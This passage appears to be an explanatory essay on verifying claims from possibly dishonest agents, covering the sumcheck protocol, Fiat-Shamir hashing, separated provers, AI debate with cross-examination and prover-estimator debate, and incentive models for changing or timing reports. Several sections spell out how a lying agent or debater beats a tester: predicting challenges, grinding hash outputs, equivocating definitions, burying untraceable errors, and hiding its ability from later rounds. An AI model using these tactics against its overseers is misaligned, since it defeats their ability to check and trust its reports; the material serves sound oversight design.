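| Second polynomial | 7*Y* + 5 | 2*Y* + 10 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| Value at the challenge 20 | 44 | 50 |
| Tester's own value of *g*(5, 20) | 44 | 44 |
| Decision | accept | refuse |

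The lying agent passed both consistency checks. The tester found the lie by calculating a single value of *g*, without ever learning the true polynomials.

With only four terms, the tester could just add them up itself. But with 40 variables, the sum has about a trillion terms, while the tester receives only 40 short polynomials and calculates one value. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol as converting a claim about 2*ᴺ* evaluations into "a single evaluation at a randomly chosen point".

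Many claims that do not look like sums can be rewritten as sums. For the three product checks, let *x*, *y* and *z* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The polynomial *xy* + *xz* + *yz* − 2*xyz* is 1 if at least two checks passed and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all eight outcomes is 4, the number the tester would approve. An agent can also claim that a long list of conditions has no solution by claiming that a sum is 0. The prime must be larger than the greatest possible count, because modulo 101 a problem with 101 solutions would appear to have none. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) uses sumcheck as its main tool for verifying the output of an entire computation. Adi Shamir built on the protocol to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long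 it takes.

### The probability that a lie survives

A lying agent can succeed only if a challenge turns its false claim into a true one. In the first round, its false line agrees with the true line at no more than one of the 101 points, so this happens with probability at most 1/101. If it does, the agent can answer truthfully from then on, and the tester will accept. If not, the agent enters the second round with a false claim and has another chance of at most 1/101. The probability that the agent succeeds is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2 percent.

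The same reasoning applies to any number of variables. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) points out that after an unlucky first challenge, the rest of the protocol is another sumcheck with one variable fewer and an incorrect claimed sum. If the polynomials have degree at most *d*, each round gives the agent a chance of at most *d* divided by the size of the field, |F|. With *n* variables,

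soundness error ≤ *nd*/|F|.

Here *d* can be the highest power of any single variable. The term *xy* multiplies two variables, so *g* has a total degree of 2, but it has degree 1 in each variable. Using the total degree would give a bound of 4/101. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the degree per variable gives the tighter bound. Researchers have also checked the proof by computer, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on that work.

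In practice, the tester uses a much larger prime. With 40 variables, degree 2 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is 80/(2⁶¹ − 1), or less than 1 in 10¹⁶.

The tester must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Suppose it accepted 3*X* + 3 − *X*¹⁰⁰ in the first round. Modulo 101, *X*¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every *X* except 0, so this polynomial agrees with the true line 3*X* + 2 everywhere except at 0. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 5, which add up to the claimed 8. The tester would miss the lie at 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

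### A challenge the agent knows in advance

The bound assumes that the agent sends each polynomial before it learns the challenge. Suppose instead that the agent knows the first challenge will be 5. It needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, so that it passes the check, and whose value at 5 is 17, so that its next claim is true. The line 59*X* + 25 meets both conditions:

- At 0 and 1 its values are 25 and 84, which add up to 109, or 8.
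- At 5 its value is 295 + 25 = 320, or 17.

The agent then sends the true polynomial 7*Y* + 5 in the second round and passes every remaining check, whatever the second challenge is.

An agent could prepare such a line for any first challenge except 51. Since 51 is one half modulo 101, a line's value at 51 is half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so a wrong sum gives a wrong value there. If the agent knows any other first challenge in advance, its chance of success rises from about 2 percent to certainty. Partial knowledge also helps. If the agent knows that the tester always picks one of ten numbers, it can prepare for one of them and succeed in the first round alone at least a tenth of the time. For the same reason, requests for evidence have to be unpredictable.

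### Replacing the tester with a hash function

In sumcheck, the tester sends only random numbers, called challenges. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way for the agent to generate the challenges in such protocols without a tester. The agent computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can then publish the whole proof in one message, and anyone can recompute the challenges and check the proof.

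The agent cannot choose the challenge 5 and then send 59*X* + 25, because the hash function computes the challenge from the polynomial. But it can try many polynomials in private and publish only the one that works. Modulo 101, there are 101 lines whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. If the hash function behaves like a random choice, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of these lines gets the challenge the agent needs. If none does, the agent can try about a hundred second polynomials for each first polynomial, so it is almost certain to find a false proof that passes.

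A tester that asked the questions itself would notice the failed attempts, but when the hash function supplies the questions, an agent can hide them, just as it can hide commitments it makes and discards. The field therefore has to be so large that even an enormous number of attempts would fail. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and polynomials of degree 2, an agent would need about 10¹⁸ attempts, which an attacker with many computers might manage.

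A larger field does not remove every weakness. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) explains that the method is secure if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function and the original protocol stays sound when the agent can go back and try again. But real hash functions are fixed calculations, and researchers had long ago designed protocols specifically so that the method would be insecure with any real hash function.

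In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the problem also affects natural protocols of a kind people use in practice. Roughly, an attacker who can choose the computation that the proof is about can include the hash function in it. The computation can then work out the challenge, which puts the attacker in a similar position to the agent who knew the challenge would be 5.

The result's practical importance is less clear. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it theoretically exciting, but he considered the circumstances still "highly contrived" and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Fenzi has since extended the limitations to R1CS, a common format for writing a computation as a system of equations.

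### Questioning two agents separately

A tester can also obtain answers that limit one another by questioning two agents who cannot communicate. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. The agents may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can message the other or hear the other's questions.

For example, suppose two agents claim they can colour four points with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Every point is linked to every other, so the claim is false. The tester tosses a coin. On heads, it asks both agents for the colour of one randomly chosen point and expects the same answer. On tails, it picks a random link, asks each agent for the colour of a different end and expects different answers.

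If the agents could talk to each other, they would always pass. They would compare questions, then name the same colour for the same point and different colours for different points. They could invent a new colouring for each pair of questions, so their answers would not have to come from a single one.

Each separated agent has to choose a colour for every point before it knows what the tester will ask the other. If the agents use the same colouring, at least one of the six links joins two points of the same colour, and the tester finds it with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If their colourings differ at even one point, the tester notices with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. With their best strategy, the agents therefore pass 11 rounds in 12 on average and have about a 1.3 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds.

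The tester's random choice matters as much as the separation. If the agents knew which link the tester would ask about, they could agree on different colours for its two ends and put the unavoidable clash on another link.

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to build cryptography without assuming that certain calculations are too hard. One agent commits to a bit, a 0 or a 1, and the other opens the commitment without having seen the tester's messages to the first. The second agent can change the bit with probability at most 1/2, which falls to 1/2*ⁿ* if the agents commit to the same bit *n* times. Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that adding a third agent would not let the tester verify anything more. In 1988 nobody knew whether two agents let it verify more than one agent does. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later proved that two agents can convince a tester of any true claim in NEXP, a class that contains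 PSPACE and that most researchers believe is larger.

### Ambiguous claims in AI debate

Researchers have tried to apply these ideas to arguments in ordinary language. In AI *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person judges who won. The judge may be unable to answer the original question, but the debaters break it down until they disagree about something simple.

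*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater that has written a large program and an opponent that reviews it. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The debater traces the calculation, and the opponent objects to a single step, which uses a software library. They then disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without understanding the program.

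As in sumcheck, the first debater has to support a false claim with further claims, at least one of which should also be false. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this works when people debate physics puzzles, and reported in 2020 that ambiguous language often let the dishonest debater avoid being caught.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She supports this with two claims:

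- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If her opponent challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true if "between" includes both ends of the range, but then the ranges overlap and she has counted 5 twice. If the second range leaves out 5, the ranges no longer overlap, but the second claim is false. She can defend whichever claim he challenges because the judge looks at only one of them.

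In sumcheck, the agent also splits a total into two parts, the values of its polynomial at 0 and 1. But it cannot reinterpret the polynomial 4*X* + 2 after it sees the challenge.

An opponent who notices the trick with "between" can ask what the word means before choosing which claim to challenge. This is harder when the ambiguity is less obvious. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg containing a large air bubble, the debaters argued about "the displacement due to the iceberg". The phrase could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and the argument depended on switching between the two. A debater who can write only a few lines may not have room to define every such phrase, and honest debaters also use ambiguous phrases.

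### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Barnes and Christiano's solution was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the answers to the judge. The copy has no access to what happened after that point, so it cannot choose the definition that suits the claim now under attack.

In the example with primes, the opponent asks a copy of the debater from before the challenge whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the opponent attacks the addition, since the two ranges overlap. If it says no, he attacks the second claim, since 7 is the only prime left. If the debater later uses a different definition, the opponent shows the judge both answers. The copy and the debater are like the two suspects in separate rooms. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE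 to NEXP.

People cannot be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested that each debater have a teammate who waits outside the room and can later answer without having heard the argument. They had not tested this version. They had found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not report how often it led judges to the right answer.

A debater can still avoid committing itself by replying that the question makes no sense or that neither definition is quite right. The judge should then not let it rely on the disputed term, but this requires the judge to recognise the evasion. An opponent could also abuse the procedure by asking something so obscure that two copies of an honest debater might answer differently.

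Cross-examination by itself also does not expose a false account that the debater settled on from the start, because every copy can give the same false answers. The opponent then knows that the error will stay in one place, but still has to find it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that even a correct verdict does not control what else a debater conveys through its choice of arguments.

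### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes described the difficulty of finding the error as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a long argument that contains an error, without either debater knowing where it is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but have nothing specific to challenge. Suppose it has to choose between two halves of the remaining argument ten times in a row, and only one half contains the error each time. If it guesses every time, it reaches the error with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

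The tester in sumcheck doesn't need to know where the error is. If the agent sends 4*X* + 2, its value is false at 100 of the 101 points, so a random challenge almost always leads to a false claim. In an ordinary argument, by contrast, the error may affect only one statement out of hundreds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to overcome this problem with *prover-estimator debate*. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The second, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true, so he does not have to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to many of her claims, and she cannot reliably show which of his estimates is wrong.

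The method requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. She has to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one she can construct efficiently. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, but the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

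Even with the correction, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how she plays. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice lists the smaller claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

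Suppose everyone agrees to believe a statement if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the statement is false by this rule, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of those 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single error could change the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding one could be as low as 1/50. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive to errors.

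The probability of exposing a false claim falls quickly as an argument gains layers. With a chance of 1/4 at each of three layers, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate 191 times raises this to 95 percent and takes 191 judgments, since the judge considers one claim per debate. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments. With a chance of 1/50 at each layer, however, a single debate would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of exposing the false claim.

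Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's judgments but no information about how they reach them. If errors can be hidden so well that Bob has only a 1/*ρ* chance of finding one at each of *d* layers, the number of judgments must grow at least in proportion to *ρᵈ*. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

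### The rule that ordinary language lacks

Sumcheck avoids this problem because it has an exact rule for what a false answer implies. If the claimed sum is wrong, any polynomial that matches it must also be wrong, and a wrong polynomial of low degree has the wrong value at nearly every point. Ordinary language has no such rule. An engineer might say a bridge is safe because the steel is strong enough and the traffic is light. Showing that the bridge is unsafe would not show that either statement is false, because both could be true and the foundations could be weak.

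In the protocol of Li and colleagues, everyone agrees at the start on how the smaller claims determine the larger one, which provides part of the missing rule. In the example with published papers, a false conclusion then means Alice is wrong about at least 17 of them. But she may be right about the other 49, whereas almost every value of a false polynomial is wrong.

Interactive proofs such as Shamir's go further because they do not treat the calculation as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods could work for human judgment, since one would essentially have to read the code behind it. In the last step of sumcheck, the tester used the formula to calculate *g*(5, 20) exactly, even though *x* and *y* were only supposed to be 0 or 1. A person, by contrast, can judge whether a product should be approved when a check passed or failed, but not what should happen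 if its result was 5.

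## When an honest agent changes its account

An agent that follows the sumcheck procedure passes every check, so the tester can reject any agent that fails one. Outside mathematics, honest agents change their accounts too, so the tester has to judge what a change means.

### Four reasons why two reports differ

Suppose an agent reports on Monday that the third product check passed and on Friday that it failed. At least four things could explain the change.

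| Reason | Example | What the difference proves |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The agent knew the result and misreported it once | One report is false, but not which one |
| A correction | The agent misread the log on Monday and noticed on Thursday | One report is false, but not that the agent knew |
| New information | On Monday the agent gave its best guess, and on Thursday it read the log | The guess and the log disagree, though both reports may have been honest |
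| A change in the thing reported | The check passed on Monday and failed when the agent ran it again on Thursday | Nothing, because both reports are true |

The tester sees the same two reports in all four cases. To narrow the possibilities, the tester can have the agent state in every report what time it is describing and how it knows. If Monday's log contains a failure, that is hard to reconcile with an earlier report that "the log from Monday shows a pass", but it is compatible with "it should have passed".

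The earlier definition of consistency assumes that the state stays the same. If the state can change, the tester should check whether a state that fits the first report could have turned into one that fits the second in the time between them. For example, a battery can be at 20 percent charge in one report and 90 percent two hours later, and both reports can be true. But if a woman says she is 40 and a year later says she is 30, at least one of her statements is false.

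An agent can also change its account for more than one reason. An agent that lied in an earlier report may tell the truth in a later one, and the changed account is then more useful to the tester than anything the agent reported before.

### How a change affects the probability of a lie

Suppose 5 percent of agents lie. Of the liars, 30 percent later change their account, but so do 10 percent of the honest agents, for the innocent reasons in the table. Among 10,000 agents, 150 liars and 950 honest agents change their account. An agent that does so has a 150/1,100, or about 14 percent, chance of being a liar. That is nearly three times the original 5 percent, but about six in seven of the agents that change their account are still honest.

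Now suppose the liars prepare their story in advance, and only 5 percent of them ever change their account. The honest agents behave as before.

| | Liars | Honest agents | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared liars: account changes | 150 | 950 | 14% |
| Unprepared liars: account stays the same | 350 | 8,550 | 4% |
| Prepared liars: account changes | 25 | 950 | 3% |
| Prepared liars: account stays the same | 475 | 8,550 | 5% |

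If liars prepare their accounts, a change in an agent's account lowers the probability that it is lying from 5 percent to about 3 percent. A tester that treated the change as a sign of lying would accuse 38 honest agents for every liar.

Whether a change of account makes a lie more or less likely depends only on whether liars or honest agents change more often. The tester starts with odds of 1 to 19 that an agent is lying and multiplies them by the ratio of the liars' rate of change to the honest agents' rate, which is 3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Even if every liar changed its account, the probability of a lie after a change would be only 500/1,450, or 34 percent, because honest agents far outnumber liars. These figures are illustrative, and a tester needs the rates for its own agents to know whether a change is evidence of lying.

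The tester can do better by asking an agent for evidence of its reason for the change. Suppose 800 of the 950 honest agents can produce a dated log of a repeated check, and no liar can. If the liars are unprepared, 150 honest agents and 150 liars change their accounts without such a log, so an agent in this group is as likely to be lying as honest.

### Charging for inconsistent reports

If the true value hardly ever changes, the tester can penalize the agent for each inconsistency. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2023) designs such a penalty for electricity bills. Most American households with solar panels have no battery, so they send their power to the grid and draw what they use from it. Under net metering, a common billing rule, they pay only for the difference between what they draw and what they send. As a result,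 they pay less than their share of the cost of the grid, and other customers pay the rest. The electricity company would like to charge for total consumption, but its meter measures only the difference.

Under the proposed rule, the household reports its total consumption every month. It can report any amount at or above the meter reading, and it pays for what it reports. From the second month on, it also pays a penalty of *r* times the difference between this month's report and the last one. True consumption is constant in the model, so an honest household never pays a penalty.

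In the simplest version, the meter shows the full consumption with probability *p* and zero otherwise. Suppose a household consumes 100 units a month at a price of 1 per unit, with *p* = 1/2 and two months left. The meter shows zero in the first month. If the household reports zero, it saves 100. In the second month, there is a 1/2 chance that the meter shows 100, which forces the household to report 100 and pay a penalty of 100*r*. Otherwise it reports zero again and saves another 100. On average, lying saves 150 and adds 50*r* in penalties, so the household gains nothing on average by lying if *r* is at least 3.

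The same comparison works for *T* months. A household that consumes *D* and lies until the meter exposes it saves *D* in the first month, *D* in the second with probability 1 − *p*, and so on, for an average of *D*(1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*)/*p*. It pays the penalty *rD* if the meter shows the full amount in any of the remaining *T* − 1 months. Honesty pays if

*r* ≥ (1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*) / (*p*(1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*⁻¹)).

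Wu and colleagues prove that the household tells the truth in every month if and only if the penalty rate is at least this high. With *p* = 1/2, the required rate falls from 3 for two months to 2.33 for three and about 2 for ten. In a longer game, the meter will almost certainly expose the lie, while the average saving never exceeds 200 because the lie saves nothing after it is exposed. The household tells the truth even when the meter cannot yet expose a lie, because it may do so later.

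The penalty deters the household from lying at first, but it also deters the household from correcting a lie it has already told. Once it has reported zero, it would certainly pay the penalty if it raised the report voluntarily, but if it waits, it pays only if the meter shows the full amount. No penalty rate would make it correct the report before then.

The result also depends on the meter sometimes showing the exact truth. Suppose instead that the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 100. A household that reports 99 saves 1 unit a month. The reading exceeds 99 only one month in a hundred, and then by half a unit on average. Halving the understatement halves the saving but cuts the expected penalty to a quarter. At any finite penalty rate, a small enough lie therefore saves the household more than it loses in expected penalties.

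The company can still limit the size of the lie by ensuring that the household always reports at least a share α of its consumption. To do this, it treats any reading above that share as exposure and sets *p* in the formula to the probability of such a reading. For ten months and evenly spread readings, a rate of about 2 guarantees reports of at least half the true value, 10.6 guarantees at least 90 percent, and 111 guarantees at least 99 percent.

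Such rates heavily penalize a household for honestly reporting a real change in consumption. Even at a rate of 2, a household that buys an electric car and goes from 100 units to 150 would pay a penalty of 100 for reporting the increase. Wu and colleagues mention an extension to consumption that varies within a known range, but their main results require consumption to stay constant.

### Why a weaker expert defends its first report

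Changing their minds can damage experts' reputations even when there is no formal penalty. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, since a bold move suggests he knows something. Later he becomes too reluctant to change course, since a large adjustment suggests his earlier decisions were wrong.

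In that model, admitting a past error always hurts the manager's reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that it can help if information improves over time. A consultant tells a company's owner whether a project looks good or bad, then receives a better signal and reports again. The owner decides whether to invest, and later everyone learns how good the project was. Only the consultant knows whether he is smart or mediocre, and his future pay depends on how likely the owner thinks he is to be smart.

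Suppose one consultant in ten is smart and the rest are mediocre. A smart consultant's first signal is right 80 percent of the time and his second 90 percent. A mediocre consultant's first signal is right 50 percent of the time and his second 60 percent. If the consultants all reported honestly, the owner would judge them as follows after learning the truth.

| First report | Final report | Probability that the consultant is smart |
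|---|---|---|
| right | right | 21% |
| wrong | right | 6% |
| right | wrong | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% |

A mediocre consultant may receive a second signal that contradicts his first report. If he changes his report, he will be right with probability 0.6, and the owner's estimate of him will average 5.5 percent. If he repeats his first report, he will probably be wrong twice, but with probability 0.4 he will be right both times and look like someone who knew from the start. The owner's estimate will then average 9.1 percent, so he prefers to repeat a report that he thinks is probably false.

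The owner anticipates this and gives less credit for consistency. If pay is proportional to perceived ability, then in equilibrium the mediocre consultant repeats his first report about 31 percent of the time when his two signals conflict. The smart consultant always reports his second signal. When his signals conflict, the second is right with probability 0.69, so he has more to lose by defending the first.

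Before the truth is known, the owner can judge only whether the two reports agree. A smart consultant's signals conflict 26 percent of the time, and a mediocre one's half the time. If both were honest, a change of mind would suggest mediocrity. But if the mediocre consultant hides more than 48 percent of his conflicts, he changes his mind less often than the smart one, and a change becomes a sign of ability. The prepared liars in the earlier example had the same effect.

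Li shows that this happens when the owner's later decisions depend heavily on accurate advice. She then values an expert she trusts fully far more than one she half trusts, so pay rises steeply as perceived ability nears the top of its range, and the gamble on being right twice becomes more attractive. If pay grows with the square of perceived ability, solving the model with the figures above gives a mediocre consultant who repeats himself in about half of the conflicts, just past the threshold. *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li 2003), an earlier version of the work, has a table for the same figures in which the threshold comes later, when pay grows with the fifth power.

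The result also requires that consultants know their own ability and that the smart consultant gain more confidence from his second signal than the mediocre one does. If consultants don't know their ability, a change of mind always counts against them. To see how the second condition can fail, suppose the smart consultant's signals were right 80 and 85 percent of the time, while the mediocre consultant's second signal was right 70 percent of the time. When his two signals conflicted, the smart consultant would put the probability that the second was right at 0.59, against 0.70 for the mediocre one. In such cases both types may repeat their first report, which makes the second report worthless to the owner.

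### One report or two

The owner could avoid the problem by asking only for a final report. The consultant then has no earlier position to defend and reports his second signal honestly, but the owner never learns the first signal. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't reveal it either, because the consultant gives his second signal in both to look consistent as well as accurate. The owner can get an honest first report only by asking before the second signal arrives.

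Li finds that successive reports are better than a single final report when the owner needs a precise estimate. Two reports of "good" are stronger grounds for investing than "bad" followed by "good", but the final report is "good" in both cases. A single final report is better when the owner only needs to know which outcome is more likely, when most consultants are mediocre, or when the mediocre ones improve faster. But the owner may not be able to prevent early reports, since a smart consultant may volunteer one to show how quickly he learns.

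A third report can make the second one less honest. If the last signal is very accurate, a mediocre consultant can stick to his first report in the second round and still switch to the right answer in the third.

When experts choose when to speak, their timing also affects how much others believe them. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, find equilibria in which an analyst's earlier predictions are more credible than later ones. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a later one hurts it more.

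### The cost of punishing every change

A tester that punishes every change in an agent's account penalizes honest agents whose situation has changed. It also loses information, because experts withhold what they have learned since their first report, and agents that have lied or made a mistake don't admit it.

The loss can be large even if few agents have a reputation worth imitating. In an example from Li, only one consultant in a thousand is smart. His first signal is right 95 percent of the time, and his second is always right. The other 999 are merely guessing in their first report, and their second signal is right 90 percent of the time. But when the second signal contradicts their first report, they suppress it half of the time, so their final reports are right only 70 percent of the time.

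The tester can encourage corrections by penalizing them less than errors it discovers itself. Suppose an agent notices a mistake in its first report, and the tester would find the mistake with probability 0.3 and impose a penalty of 100. The expected penalty for staying silent is 30, so the agent volunteers a correction only if the penalty for correcting is less than 30. If the tester penalizes every change by 100, whatever the reason, the agent waits to see whether the tester finds the mistake.

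If an agent can correct its reports at any time without penalty, it can lie first and correct the report only when the tester is about to check it. The tester can reduce this by accepting corrections with little or no penalty only until it announces what it will check. The agent then has to decide whether to correct its report before it knows whether the tester will check it.

### Evidence with and without a date

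A date can show that two reports are about different moments, so that both can be true. It also affects when an agent chooses to show its evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a state that switches at random between good and bad. At a random moment, the agent privately obtains one piece of evidence of the state at that moment. It can show the evidence at once, later or never, but cannot falsify it. The agent wants the tester to be as confident as possible, at all times, that the state is currently good, but cares less about the distant future. The evidence carries a date that the tester can verify in one version of the model, but not in the other.

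Suppose a working machine fails after a month on average, and a broken one takes a month on average to repair. Without any logs, the tester thinks the machine is working with probability 0.5. A log dated a month ago raises this to 0.57 if it records a pass and lowers it to 0.43 if it records a failure. If the logs are undated, the tester has to guess how old each one is.

When evidence is dated, the only equilibrium is for the agent to show good evidence immediately, because waiting cannot make it look fresher. If the agent waits until Friday to show the log of a pass from Monday, the tester then believes the same thing as if it had seen the log on Monday. The agent has only missed out on the tester's higher belief during the days in between.

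The agent shows bad evidence after a delay. While the agent is silent, the tester suspects that it may be hiding a recent failure. An old failure matters less because the machine has probably had time to change, and showing it ends the suspicion because the agent never gets more than one piece of evidence. The agent therefore waits until showing the old failure would leave the tester as confident that the machine works as silence would. If the machine is equally likely to be working or broken at the start and the evidence arrives after two months on average, this takes about 35 days. By then, the tester puts the probability that the machine works at about 0.45 either way. After that, the probability would stay there if the agent remained silent but recover towards 0.5 if the agent revealed the failure.

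If evidence is undated, the agent may hold back even good evidence. If the tester expected agents to show a pass at once, it would treat any pass as fresh, so an agent could gain by waiting a little. The agent loses little by waiting if the tester already thinks the machine is probably working. With the machine above and an agent that discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a month, some agents delay good evidence in every equilibrium if the tester's initial probability that the machine works is above 0.6.

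Kolb and Zhou describe the delay for machines that cannot be repaired. In their main equilibrium, if the initial belief is high enough, agents at first show nothing, and unseen passes accumulate. Agents then begin to show them at random moments, at a rate that eventually rises so fast that no old passes remain. After that, they show each new pass immediately. The old passes have to come out gradually because if all agents released theirs on the same day, the tester would assume that many were old, and an agent could make its own look new by waiting a moment longer.

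Missing dates also lead agents to delay releasing bad evidence, because they can no longer prove that a failure is old. An agent that is impatient enough may hide bad evidence for an arbitrarily long time. In one equilibrium, agents release bad evidence only on regularly spaced dates. Hidden failures grow older on average between these dates, so revealing one on the next date does less damage.

The agent gains nothing on average from this freedom. Like the buyer who faces Milgrom's salesman, the tester is right on average with or without dates, so delay helps the agent in some cases and hurts it in others. But the tester loses, because it learns less and often learns it later. It can benefit from requiring dated evidence if it can verify the date.

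### When to ask for new evidence

A tester can also decide when the agent must report. In the United States, patients waiting for a liver have a score based on laboratory results, and sicker patients have higher scores and higher priority. Transplant centres must renew the score every seven days for the sickest patients and as rarely as once a year for others, but may report new results at any time. According to *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026), records show that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but tend to hold back those that lower it until the deadline.

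The model has two periods. The state is favourable or unfavourable in each and usually stays the same. At the end, the tester wants to approve only if the current state is favourable, while the agent always wants approval. In each period, the agent can take a test that reveals the state but lowers both sides' payoffs, and sometimes it learns the state without a test. It can hide a result but not falsify one. The tester commits to a policy for when to request a test and when to approve, and it refuses any agent that fails to deliver a requested result.

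If the tester could rely on the agent to report everything, and testing was neither very cheap nor very expensive, the tester would never ask for a test in the first period. It would ask for one in the second only if it had received no result in the first. An agent can exploit this by taking an early test on its own initiative and reporting the result only if it is favourable, in which case the tester asks for nothing more.

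To prevent this, the tester should ask for a new test after good news but not after bad news.

| Result reported in the first period | Rule that ignores the agent's incentives | Best rule when the agent would exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| favourable | no new test | new test |
| unfavourable | no new test | no new test |
| none | new test | new test |

Suppose the state is initially favourable with probability 0.7 and stays the same with probability 0.8. In each period, the agent learns the state without testing with probability 0.2. Approval is worth 1 to the agent, and a test reduces its payoff by 0.2. A correct decision is worth 1 to the tester, and a test reduces its payoff by 0.24. Under the rule that ignores incentives, the early test raises the agent's chance of approval from 0.64 to 0.71, which outweighs the slightly larger expected loss from testing. The tester then decides wrongly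 19 percent of the time, mostly because the state has worsened since the favourable report.

Under the better rule, the tester approves only if it sees a favourable result in the second period. The tester then decides wrongly about 1 percent of the time, and the agent takes 0.94 tests on average instead of 1. The agent has no reason to test early, because a favourable early result no longer spares it the later test. It also has no reason to hide an unfavourable result that it learned for free, because its chances in the second period are too poor to make another test worthwhile.

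When testing costs both sides more, the tester may do better to keep the original schedule but promise to approve any agent that reported a favourable result in the first period, even if the agent later volunteers an unfavourable one. The agent then loses nothing by reporting the change, but the tester has agreed not to act on it.

Both rules come from a model with only two periods and tests that are never wrong. For liver patients, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest that the authorities could require the next test sooner after a result that raises a patient's priority.

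## How an agent plans its early reports

A transplant centre that holds back an unfavourable result until the deadline is choosing its report with a later decision in mind. Any agent that expects more questions can plan the same way, using what game theorists call *backward induction*. It starts with the last round, where it has no later questions to consider, and works out how well it would do there after each possible history. It then uses those results to choose its report in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

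Suppose a capable agent gains 2 in the first round by reporting its ability. The tester then sets a stricter standard in the second round, which leaves the agent 3 worse off in that round than if it had hidden its ability. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the second round compared with the first. Telling the truth pays only if

2 ≥ 3δ, or δ ≤ 2/3.

An agent may give the second round little weight because it is impatient or because the round may never happen. A patient agent reports its ability if it thinks the tester will return with probability 0.6, and hides it if it thinks the probability is 0.8. An agent that wants to avoid limiting its later claims can also make its first claim ambiguous, as the debater did with her primes.

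If the tester binds itself not to use the first report to set the second standard, the agent gains 2 by telling the truth and loses nothing later, so it reports truthfully no matter how much weight it gives the second round.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*, after the tool that turns in only one direction. In a centrally planned economy, a factory that exceeded its production target could expect a higher target the next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a factory manager who weighs the reward for producing more now against higher targets later. The planner in the model fixes in advance the rule for raising targets.

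Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners rarely bind themselves in this way. In their model, the planner sees the first year's output and then sets the scheme that suits it best for the second. The factory has either high or low productivity. The planner can get a productive factory to reveal itself, but may have to pay a higher bonus per unit of output than if there were only one year.

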